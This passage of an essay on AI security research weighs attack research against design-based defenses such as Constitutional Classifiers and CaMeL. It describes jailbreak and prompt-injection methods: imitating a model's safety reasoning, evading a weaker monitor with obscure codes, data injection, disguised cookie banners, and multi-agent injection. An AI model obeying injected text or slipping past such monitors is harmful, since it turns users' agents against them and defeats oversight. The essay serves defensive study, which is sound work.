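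The curl record also shows that one search finding few flaws is weak evidence that few remain. Mythos found only one low-severity problem in its first scan, and many people took this as a sign that others had already checked the code thoroughly. Stenberg agreed that decades of careful work had paid off, but warned in his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that security problems remained. He reported in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* that 18 vulnerabilities were waiting to be announced with the next release, up from 13 a week earlier.

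AI tools may also have made each patch more valuable. Stenberg noticed that people using them often report the same flaws in detail. Rescorla had assumed that different searchers find different flaws, but he recognized that if everyone found them in the same order, someone else would soon find any flaw the first finder kept quiet about. When attackers and defenders use similar tools, a patch is more likely to fix a flaw that an attacker was about to find. This probably applies to jailbreaks too, since many attackers start from the same public examples.

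But developers also have to check reported flaws and fix the real ones. In May, Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving security reports four to five times as fast as in 2024, in a post that Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Stenberg recounts that the curl team worked through one batch of 45 AI-generated reports and confirmed five vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. At Mozilla, more than 100 people contributed code to fix Firefox.

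The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, provided that they can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. Developers of hosted models have an advantage in delivering fixes, because developers who release a model's parameters can't patch the copies that people have already downloaded.

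### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known evidence that deployed models are becoming harder to break comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI measured how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in two leading systems released six months apart. The first system took 10 minutes and the second took more than 7 hours, which AISI reported as a 40-fold difference in expert effort.

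The two times measure different things, so the 40-fold gap between them doesn't necessarily mean that the developer is running out of flaws to fix. The experts used an attack that was already public on the first system, but had to develop a new one for the second. Ten minutes was therefore roughly the time needed to find and apply a known attack that the developer hadn't blocked. If the developer had blocked it, the first system might have taken much longer, and we don't know how much of the gap would have remained.

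The comparison also covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended kinds of request. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said his team took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A developer can make large gains in one area while leaving others almost unprotected. AISI even found that some harmful requests needed no jailbreak because the model answered them. Jailbreak times also varied among the latest models from different companies, with some taking about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours.

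A better test for depletion would be to attack one system repeatedly, patch it after each success, and record how long each new jailbreak took. A steep rise in those times would suggest a small supply of flaws, as in the system with 20. AISI's two times can't show this because they come from one successful attack on each of two different systems.

AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The second system therefore still failed by the worst-case standard. But breaking it took seven hours of expert work, which is a real obstacle, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. AISI also argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can give society time to prepare before dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available.

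### More capable models are not much harder to break

An alternative explanation is that newer models are smarter and therefore better at recognizing harmful requests. Davies recalled that people used to expect this. If it were true, robustness would improve as a by-product of general progress, and attack research and patching would deserve little credit.

AISI checked this with data from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan. It compared each model's score on GPQA, a standard test of capability, with how well the model resisted a selection of attacks from the competition. The correlation was positive but weak ($R^2$ = 0.097), so differences in capability accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in robustness. Davies acknowledged that GPQA is only a rough measure of capability. The comparison also measured robustness by attack success rates rather than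 hours of expert effort.

The gap between 5 hours and 10 minutes is stronger evidence, because both times come from the same model. General capability can't explain why the model took about 30 times as long to break for one kind of request as for another. Davies attributes the difference to the companies deliberately investing in protections against particular kinds of misuse.

A model's capability can even help an attacker. Many systems use a smaller, weaker model to monitor conversations. If the main model understands an obscure language or code that the monitor doesn't, an attacker can use that language or code to talk to the main model without the monitor understanding.

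AISI credits the progress to extra layers of protection, including new safety training and real-time monitoring, and to companies' greater efforts to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. It doesn't estimate how much each contributed, so the evidence supports giving patching some of the credit but doesn't show how much. AISI's staff work with the companies on fixing jailbreaks, so they know the process well but aren't neutral about its value.

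Protection remained uneven in 2026. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak would cost more than 200 times as much for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol as for Grok 4.5. These costs can't be converted into AISI's hours of expert work.

### Constitutional Classifiers

AISI names Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as one of the added safeguards. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the system, which uses separate classifiers to check inputs and outputs rather than relying on the main model to refuse.

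The "constitution" is a set of definitions of harmful and permitted content. Developers use it to generate large amounts of synthetic text, then train the classifiers on this text. They also vary the examples so that the classifiers learn to handle different forms of the same content. When a new threat appears, they can revise the definitions and generate new training data.

This can make a patch cover much more than the reported attack. In the earlier example with 1,000 flaws, 19 patches that each removed one flaw left the average wait at about half an hour. If each patch had removed a tenth of the remaining flaws, about 135 would be left after 19 patches, and the average wait would be 3.7 hours. The tenth is only illustrative, but the example shows why how many flaws each patch removes can matter more than the number of patches.

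The original system has two classifiers. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. This helps against many kinds of jailbreak, because the harmful content has to appear in the answer however the attacker got the model to produce it. Anthropic's researchers say it mitigates attacks including GCG's optimized suffixes and many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of the behavior they want. The input classifier checks the user's message and can catch attempts to get around the output classifier, such as a request for an answer in code that would look harmless on its own.

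Red-teamers tested the defense for thousands of hours. AISI also attacked it, and Davies says his team reported a number of attacks and worked with Anthropic to fix them. The published accounts don't list each attack alongside the change it led to, so we can't calculate how much robustness an hour of red-teaming added.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the successor, shows more clearly how knowledge of attacks can change a design. It introduced an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it, to stop obfuscation attacks that disguise harmful content so that it looks innocent on its own. If a user tells the model to replace the names of chemicals with the names of fruit, the answer might pass for a recipe, but a classifier that also sees the instruction can detect the harmful content. A patch that only blocked fruit names would not have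 stopped attackers from using other codes.

Any filter that checks every conversation also has to avoid blocking legitimate users. If a service handles ten million harmless requests a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent would wrongly block 10,000 of them. Anthropic's researchers tried to limit false alarms in the original system by using large pools of harmless questions and answers. For the successor, they suggested that training data more representative of real traffic could further improve the classifiers.

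Computing power is the other constraint, because running a large classifier on every conversation takes a lot of it. The successor therefore works in stages, running a more demanding check only on content that a lighter one has flagged. If the first check uses 1 unit of computing power, the second uses 50, and 2 percent of conversations reach the second, the average is 2 units per conversation instead of 50. However, an attack that gets past the first check never reaches the second, so the first has to be sensitive enough to flag anything suspicious.

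The successor also uses probes, which are classifiers that read the main model's internal activations. The model already computes these activations to produce its answer, so a probe needs little extra computation. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the combined system gave robust protection against universal jailbreaks while keeping false alarms and computation within the strict limits a commercial product needs. OpenAI uses a similar first stage in one of its systems, where a fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology.

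The gains from Constitutional Classifiers partly support both sides of the argument about attack research. The designers learned from attacks what a filter had to withstand, and red-teamers found flaws that the designers could then fix. But much of the protection came from engineering that didn't depend on attacks, such as generating training data from written definitions and making the checks efficient enough to run on every conversation. Davies found the same systems far easier to break for requests outside the protected areas, which suggests that developers could gain a lot by extending known defenses to more kinds of harm.

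*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) reports that no participant in Anthropic's bug-bounty program, which paid outsiders to look for flaws, found a universal jailbreak. An automated attack later got past even the strongest classifiers of the type the program tested. Sabolić and colleagues tested a proposed remedy and found that attackers could adapt to it too.

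## Robustness gained without new attacks

Judging whether attack research is the fastest way to make AI systems robust requires comparing it with the results of other methods, such as designing an agent so that tricking it does little harm.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

The twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke relied mainly on models to recognize or ignore an attack. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that instead assumes outside text can fool any model that reads it, and limits what a fooled model can do.

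Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. An ordinary agent reads the request and the email as one stream of text, so a sentence in the email can pass for an instruction. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

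1. A planning model reads the user's request and a description of the available tools, but never the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that gets the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the email to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value in the requested format, here an email address.
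4. The interpreter stores the address and uses it to send the reminder. The planning model never sees it.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't forward anything. The program has no forwarding step, and nothing in the email can add one.

In 2023, Willison had proposed splitting the work between two models, but Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that injected text could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program would then send the message to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore attaches tags to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that these tags record where a value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so an address taken from an untrusted email is also untrusted.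 Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that checks the tags and allows or refuses the call. A policy might allow email to known contacts and ask the user about any other address.

If the interpreter works correctly, outside text can't make the agent take an action that isn't in the plan. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity. It holds even for injections that nobody has invented yet, because it doesn't depend on the injection's content.

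Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, looked at how much protection comes from fixing the plan in advance. They sorted 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97, the attack needed a step that would never appear in the plan, such as sending money when the user had only asked for a summary of recent transactions. A fixed plan generally stops these attacks by itself. The other third could succeed within the plan, so stopping them depends on the policies.

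### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL treats the user as trusted, so it offers no protection against jailbreaks. It also offers little protection when the user tells the agent to follow instructions in outside text. Garby and colleagues included a task in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that could carry out any instructions in the file, so with the policies turned off, anyone who controlled the file could also control the agent.

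Attackers can also supply false data instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 49 percent of the time against an undefended agent and 23 percent against CaMeL in its normal mode. They never succeeded against CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks indirect influences.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, and reports a related problem. The planner has to anticipate what might appear, so it writes branches such as closing a cookie banner if there is one. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie banner, and the agent will click on it. Control-flow integrity doesn't prevent this, because the click is part of the plan.

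CaMeL's guarantee also applies to only one agent at a time. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent retrieved the data, and a coordinating agent included a summary of it in a request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. To fix this, Peters-Gill and colleagues gave the agents a separate channel for data and had the interpreter reject any request to another agent that contained text from a tool.

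Finally, the interpreter can contain mistakes. Suppose a program sets a flag to true, then changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that line, and CaMeL never marks the flag as depending on the balance. If the program then sends an email only when the flag is true, the email reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues found this leak in CaMeL, which has no formal proof that its tracking is complete, and built an alternative with computer-checked security proofs.

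### How many tasks CaMeL costs

In the June 2025 revision of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. Others have since measured larger drops in task completion. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies off and again with them on. It succeeded in 32 of 48 runs with the policies off and 18 of 48 with them on.

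*SecureClaw* (2026) compared CaMeL with two less restrictive designs, Progent and its own SecureClaw. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent and SecureClaw each completed 59 tasks, but Progent let through 24 attacks and SecureClaw let through 4. *SecureClaw* ran this comparison through its own adapter, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the downside of using the fixed plan alone, without policies, in multi-agent systems. The table's figures for completed tasks come from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment, and the figures for injections come from a multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

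| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful injections, no CaMeL | Successful injections, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. When a search returns something unexpected, an ordinary agent can try another tool, whereas CaMeL can only follow branches that the planner wrote in advance. Better planners anticipate more, and GPT-5.5 lost so little that the difference could be chance. But Fable 5, which did as well as GPT-5.5 when neither used CaMeL, lost 21 points. Operating a computer is even harder to plan in advance. Foerster and colleagues'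 plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo, and frontier models kept at most 57 percent of their usual performance.

These comparisons may overstate the practical drawbacks of the defenses. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the comparisons let the undefended agent act freely, while real products often ask the user to approve anything consequential. A system that tracks where data came from needs to ask only when an action would break a policy. In the paper's tests on AgentDojo, basic tracking cut the number of approvals by up to a third without reducing the number of completed tasks. The paper's own agent, which takes the policies into account when it plans, needed about half as many approvals as an earlier design of this type in the best case. Someone still has to write the policies, though,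 and Willison worries that users who get too many requests will start approving everything.

### Rules in ordinary code

Simpler restrictions can also withstand attackers who adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses with injections that a language model kept revising. Five of them stopped nearly all static attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, but the revised injections got past four of those five. Against the PIGuard filter, for example, the attack success rate rose from 0 to 28 percent. The exception was Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent can make. The attacker had a small budget and had no information about which defense was in place, so this was an easier test than Nasr and colleagues'.

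*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) compared nine configurations of a chatbot, one of which had no defense. The chatbot's hidden instructions contained three secrets, including an authentication token. An attacking model sent ten prompts per round and used the most successful ones to write the next batch. Screening users' messages failed in round 39, and telling the chatbot never to reveal credentials failed in round 49. Placing security rules at both the start and end of the prompt lasted until round 277.

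Only the two configurations with an output filter withstood the attacks. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any answer containing text from the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues reported no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although they also described six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would total 30,000.

This result is much narrower than it sounds. The program that scored the attacks also looked for exact matches with the hidden text, so the filter would have blocked nearly any leak that the program could detect. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase, or a secret in an encoding such as base64, could get past both the filter and the scoring program. They tested the filter on only one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with single-message attacks. Few security problems involve such a short list of forbidden strings. The lead authors also work for a company that sells this kind of testing.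 Their most useful advice is probably to keep secrets out of the prompt, because a model can't reveal a password it was never given.

### Certified robustness

Researchers can sometimes prove that no attack within the threat model will succeed against an image classifier, a property called certified robustness. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) established the standard guarantee for randomized smoothing, a widely used method.

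To classify a picture, the method makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the most common label has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other label has a probability of at most $p_B$. Then no change to the picture smaller than the radius $R$ can alter the answer:

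$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. A small change moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. A label that won by a wide margin in the old cloud must therefore still win in the new one, whatever classifier the method uses.

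With $\sigma=0.5$, the radius is about 1.16 if the classifier picks the same label for 99 percent of noisy copies, and about 0.42 if it does so for 80 percent. The program can only estimate these probabilities, so Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture to certify each result with 99.9 percent confidence.

Noise also makes pictures harder to recognize. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a standard network of the same type gets about 76 percent of pictures right. With $\sigma=0.25$, the smoothed version got 67 percent right, and 49 percent were both right and certified up to a radius of 0.5. With $\sigma=0.5$, ordinary accuracy fell to 57 percent, and 37 percent were certified up to a radius of 1. These radii are small. If an attacker spread a change of size 0.5 evenly over a picture's 150,528 values, each value would move by about a third of a step on the 255-step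 scale. The usual test on CIFAR-10 allows each value to move by up to 8 steps.

In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised the certified share at a radius of 0.5 to 71 percent in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* They used an existing image-generating model to remove the noise, then passed the result to an existing classifier, without retraining either. Two of the best-known attack researchers achieved this large gain by combining better models, with no new attack. But the guarantee covers only small changes of a specified kind, so it doesn't establish whether a language model will refuse every wording of a harmful request.

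### Longer reasoning and written rules

Language models can also become more robust by reasoning for longer before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini while letting them spend more computation on reasoning. For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell toward zero as reasoning increased, though there were important exceptions. The researchers did no adversarial training for these tasks and didn't adjust the reasoning to the attack.

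The benefit of longer reasoning depends on the model and on whether attackers can read the reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, for example because of adversarial training, so some of the gain may build on earlier attack research. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that longer reasoning can make smaller open models more robust, but found that it reduced robustness when attackers could read the reasoning. A model may write something harmful while reasoning even if it then refuses to answer, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to do so. If each word had a one in 10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, the risk would be about 1 percent over 100 words and 80 percent over 16,000.

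OpenAI also trained its reasoning models to think about written safety rules. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues gave a model a request along with the relevant rules and had it reason about how the rules applied. They used another model to grade the results and kept the good ones. They then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on those examples, so that it learned to recall the rules by itself. Further training rewarded answers that followed the rules.

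OpenAI reported in September 2024 that o1-preview scored 84 out of 100 on one of its hardest jailbreak tests, compared with 22 for GPT-4o. The two models differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the rules. The approach also gave attackers something new to target. In *H-CoT* (2025), Kuo, Zhang and colleagues added imitations of the safety reasoning that such models display to their prompts, and refusals fell from 98 percent to below 2 percent in their tests.

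### Larger models

Making models larger doesn't reliably make them more robust. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe and colleagues attacked models with under ten million to over ten billion parameters and found that, without safety training, larger models weren't consistently harder to attack. During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to improve, but each example took so much more computation that the training was less efficient overall. So scale seems to help mainly when developers also train for robustness, much as larger networks and extra data helped in image classification.

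Peters-Gill and colleagues' injection results fit this pattern. Without CaMeL, injections succeeded far more often against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro than against the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which may have been unable to carry out the attacker's instructions. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 resisted nearly all of the injections, but the attacks were static, and the developers had trained both models for safety. AISI likewise found only a weak link between capability and robustness.

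### Removing dangerous material from training data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, where a jailbreak can reach it. Developers can instead remove the relevant texts before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on data without material related to biological weapons. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training and had no visible effect on unrelated abilities.

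The attackers in this study had access to the model's parameters and tried to restore the knowledge with further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and did better than models with other safeguards in all but one comparison. The exception was an attack that altered the model's internal activations, which worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions. Combining filtering with other safeguards, such as Circuit Breakers, gave stronger protection.

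A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Filtering works best for knowledge that few legitimate users need. A developer who removed everything useful for hacking would also remove much of what a model needs to write secure software. Filtering also can't prevent prompt injection, because the attacker may only want the model to forward someone's email, which requires no special knowledge.

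### Needing some attacks and needing more

Defenders of attack research can object that all these gains still depended on it. CaMeL's developers knew about prompt injection because people had demonstrated it, and nobody would have bothered to certify image classifiers if Szegedy and colleagues hadn't found adversarial examples. Zaremba and colleagues needed attacks to measure what longer reasoning achieved.

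Defenders needed some attacks, but more of them might add little. CaMeL's design depended on knowing that outside text can act as an instruction, which was public knowledge by 2022. It also built on ideas about tracking information that computer scientists had developed in the 1970s and 1980s. A thousand more examples of prompt injection wouldn't have changed the basic design.

Defenses without a guarantee need more attacks, because the evidence for them consists of attacks that failed. Having models reason about safety rules looked more effective than it was until Kuo and colleagues tried imitating a model's reasoning. With a valid proof, nobody needs to keep testing for attacks within its threat model, though it's still worth checking whether the threat model is realistic and the software behaves as the proof assumes. Attacks can check this, but so can analysis. Garby and colleagues recognized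 the leak in CaMeL's interpreter as a version of an example from the 1970s. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated their attack on three agents, but also proved that, under mild assumptions, any such system with an untrusted tool has the same gap.

Buffer overflows show how this can happen over decades. A buffer is a block of memory that a program sets aside for data, such as a username. Programs written in C don't automatically check whether the data fits. If the data is too long, the excess overwrites whatever is stored next to the buffer, which may include the address of the code that the program will run next. An attacker who replaces that address can take over the program. In 1988, the Morris worm used this technique, among others, to spread to thousands of computers.

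Both the problem and the remedy were known by then. James Anderson had described this kind of attack in a 1972 study for the US Air Force, and Tony Hoare's team had built a compiler in the 1960s that checked every access to an array. But C was fast and programmers had written a lot of software in it, so for decades they mostly fixed overflows one at a time.

Other protections didn't require rewriting existing software. In 1998, StackGuard placed a known value next to the return address and stopped the program if that value changed. Operating systems began marking areas of memory as data so the processor would not run code stored there. Attack researchers then showed how to get around this by stringing together pieces of code already in the program, a technique Hovav Shacham generalized in 2007. Their work was useful because it showed that a whole type of protection was incomplete. Martín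 Abadi and colleagues had proposed control-flow integrity in 2005 to restrict programs to the paths their developers intended, and CaMeL applies the same idea to agents.

Languages that automatically check memory access prevent most of these flaws. In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Google reported that memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, after its programmers began writing most new code in such languages. They left much of the old code in place.

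Finding overflows in the meantime still helped, because each patch protected users and the totals helped persuade companies that switching languages was worth the expense. But the change was slow because companies had to accept the cost of new tools and wait for a safe language fast enough to replace C, not because too few attacks were known. Developers are similarly unlikely to adopt CaMeL widely while it prevents agents from completing so many ordinary tasks. Better planning and policies that require fewer approvals would probably do more to spread this kind of protection than another collection of injections.

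## Which attack research is worth doing

Some attacks are far more useful to defenders than others. Predicting which ones will be useful takes what researchers call taste, or judgment about which problems are worth working on. Even attack specialists disagree about what good taste is.

### New vulnerabilities and better exploits

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), a post on ICLR Blogposts, Javier Rando asks academics choosing their next project whether they expect to find a new vulnerability or only a better way to exploit a known one. He thinks a new vulnerability would help people understand how language model security fails, but he sees little academic interest in better exploits. In his view, jailbreaking has become like ImageNet, the image recognition benchmark on which teams competed for small gains in accuracy. He points out that people who test defenses still use the original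 GCG attack rather than its slightly stronger successors.

Rando thinks a jailbreak paper at a main conference should break a model or defense that is supposed to be robust, such as Circuit Breakers, using requests that the model's policies forbid. He also sees value in exploring the threats created by new products such as agents or models that handle images as well as text. A new fictional scenario or encoding doesn't qualify, because researchers already know that these can work. A small change that gets an attack past a patch doesn't qualify either, because researchers know that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place. He thinks researchers should avoid developing new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason.

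Rando added replies from colleagues to the post. Some said that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help. Rando agreed, and suggested asking outsiders while a project is still an idea. Others defended incremental papers because they build a community that may eventually make a breakthrough. He largely accepted this, but would rather those people worked on problems where they could make more difference. A third reply was that systems are becoming more robust. Rando thinks most of that progress comes from companies surrounding their models with other components in closed systems, which protects users but makes the underlying problem harder to study.

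Rando's criteria for choosing attack research are more useful than his distinction between vulnerabilities and exploits. AutoAttack was only a better way to exploit a known weakness, but it corrected the published robustness figures of dozens of models. It would also meet his criterion of targeting systems that people claim are robust.

An attack on a known weakness can also be valuable if it explains the weakness. In June 2026, Willison described *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Ye and colleagues asked for a guide to making cocaine, mentioned wearing a green shirt, and added text in the style of a model's private reasoning, which stated that the rules allow such advice if the user is wearing green. This could fool models such as gpt-oss-20b. Kuo and colleagues had already imitated a model's reasoning in *H-CoT* the year before, but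 Ye and colleagues also rewrote the added text to remove that style while keeping the meaning, and the average success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. The models were apparently relying on style to judge whether text was their own. Defenders can work on that problem directly, without collecting more examples of fake reasoning.

In *Why I attack*, Carlini gives a more personal reason for choosing attacks. He enjoys solving puzzles, and he thinks people are far more productive when important work also interests them. He might not be as good at building defenses, so whether an hour is better spent on attack research or on other work depends partly on the researcher.

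### Are there too many attack papers?

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, tried to measure the balance between attack and defense using the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security research. Zhang classified the papers by main contribution and removed duplicates, which left 644 attack and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 at security venues and 1.12 to 1 at AI venues. Among individual conferences, USENIX Security had 3.5 attack papers for every defense paper, while NeurIPS and ICML had slightly more defense than attack papers.

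Zhang attributes the imbalance to incentives. One success against one version of one model can be enough for an attack paper. A defense paper has to show that something works against many attacks on many models without making the models much slower or less useful, and a later attack can still overturn the result. Every new model also gives attackers a new target, which makes it easier to publish something novel. Fixing a flaw can be much harder than demonstrating it. For example, researchers can extract a neural network from a chip by measuring physical signals with ordinary laboratory equipment, but preventing this may require redesigning the hardware.

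Reviewers may also be more tolerant of unrealistic assumptions in attack papers. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who makes extra record requests to hide an improper one. The attack assumes that this person has full access to the detection model and knows about many of their colleagues' requests. But a doctor who saw 20 patients a day for seven days would observe only 140 of the about 82,000 requests in an average week of the dataset. Someone with the technical access to learn the rest could probably bypass the detector. Eykholt and colleagues argue that defenders, meanwhile, have to protect the model without counting passwords, monitoring or query limits as part of the defense.

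One counterargument is that researchers need to understand the threats before they can build good defenses. Zhang accepts this for new areas, but not for adversarial examples and other long-studied subjects. The gap also widened between 2017 and 2022, when it should have narrowed if the field were only in an early stage of discovery. Another counterargument is that good defenses already exist and the hard part is getting them into products. Zhang partly agrees and thinks engineering and maintenance also deserve more support, but still wants public research on defenses so that others can examine it. Zhang leaves open which changes to the incentives would help.

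We can't infer the right ratio from these counts, which depend heavily on which reviews Zhang included. Including duplicates, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, or 1.40 to 1. Removing one review of black-box attacks lowers the ratio to 1.10, while removing one review of certified robustness instead raises it to 1.92. The labels are also debatable. Zhang counts tools that help people evade facial recognition as attacks, though their users would call them protection. Companies also keep many of their defenses private, so counts of published papers miss them.

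Even in a perfect count, a paper that breaks twelve defenses would count the same as one that adds a new role-play scenario. This may explain why Zhang finds too many attack papers while Carlini complains that hardly anyone attacks published defenses. Both can be right if most attack papers target systems with no serious defense. The field would then have too many demonstrations that undefended models fail and too few tests of the defenses people might use. Publishing more defenses wouldn't fix this by itself, because someone would have to test those too.

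### Attackers who would knock over the stop sign

Even a well-tested defense may address a threat that no real attacker poses. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) made this criticism of research on small changes to images. Many papers justified such work by describing an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag over it. A car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind sometimes blows them down.

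"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no convincing example of a real system whose attackers would need their changes to an input to be imperceptible. People who illegally stream a boxing match, for instance, want to get past software that recognizes the broadcast. They can crop the picture or film a television screen, since their viewers will put up with obvious changes as long as they can follow the fight.

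Gilmer and colleagues also proposed a simple check called the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified pictures until the model gets one wrong. Defenses that reduce accuracy on such pictures make this attack easier. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network fails on about one picture in 19, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network fails on about one in 8. Mądry and colleagues' similar defense for handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it with small pixel changes. Gilmer and colleagues beat it by drawing a line across the digit at a random angle, which took a median of six tries and required no knowledge of the model.

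One of the paper's own authors, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed with part of this. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily and repeat them. Developers should therefore estimate how often attackers will be present. Suppose a defense lowers ordinary accuracy by $a$ points and raises accuracy under attack by $g$ points. If a share $p$ of inputs comes from attackers, the defense improves overall accuracy when

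$$p>\frac{a}{a+g}$$

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network loses 7.5 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures and gains 44 under attack, so it is worth using if more than about 15 percent of pictures come from attackers who follow the test's rules. That threshold would be lower if a mistake under attack did more damage than an ordinary mistake. Goodfellow also defended studying small changes as basic research that might help with security later.

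Carlini and colleagues replied in 2019 that working on the limited problem is useful because a model that can't resist small changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) again defended research on this restricted attacker. Their argument is a good reason to use small changes as a minimum test, but a weaker reason to spend years optimizing defenses against them, because Gilmer and colleagues noted that the best such defenses didn't seem to protect against other attacks.

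Some areas still lack evidence that real attackers use the methods researchers study. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues' finding that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients to avoid detection. Jailbreak research is easier to justify because users can type anything into a chatbot, and many people already try to get around the refusals.

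### When to publish an attack

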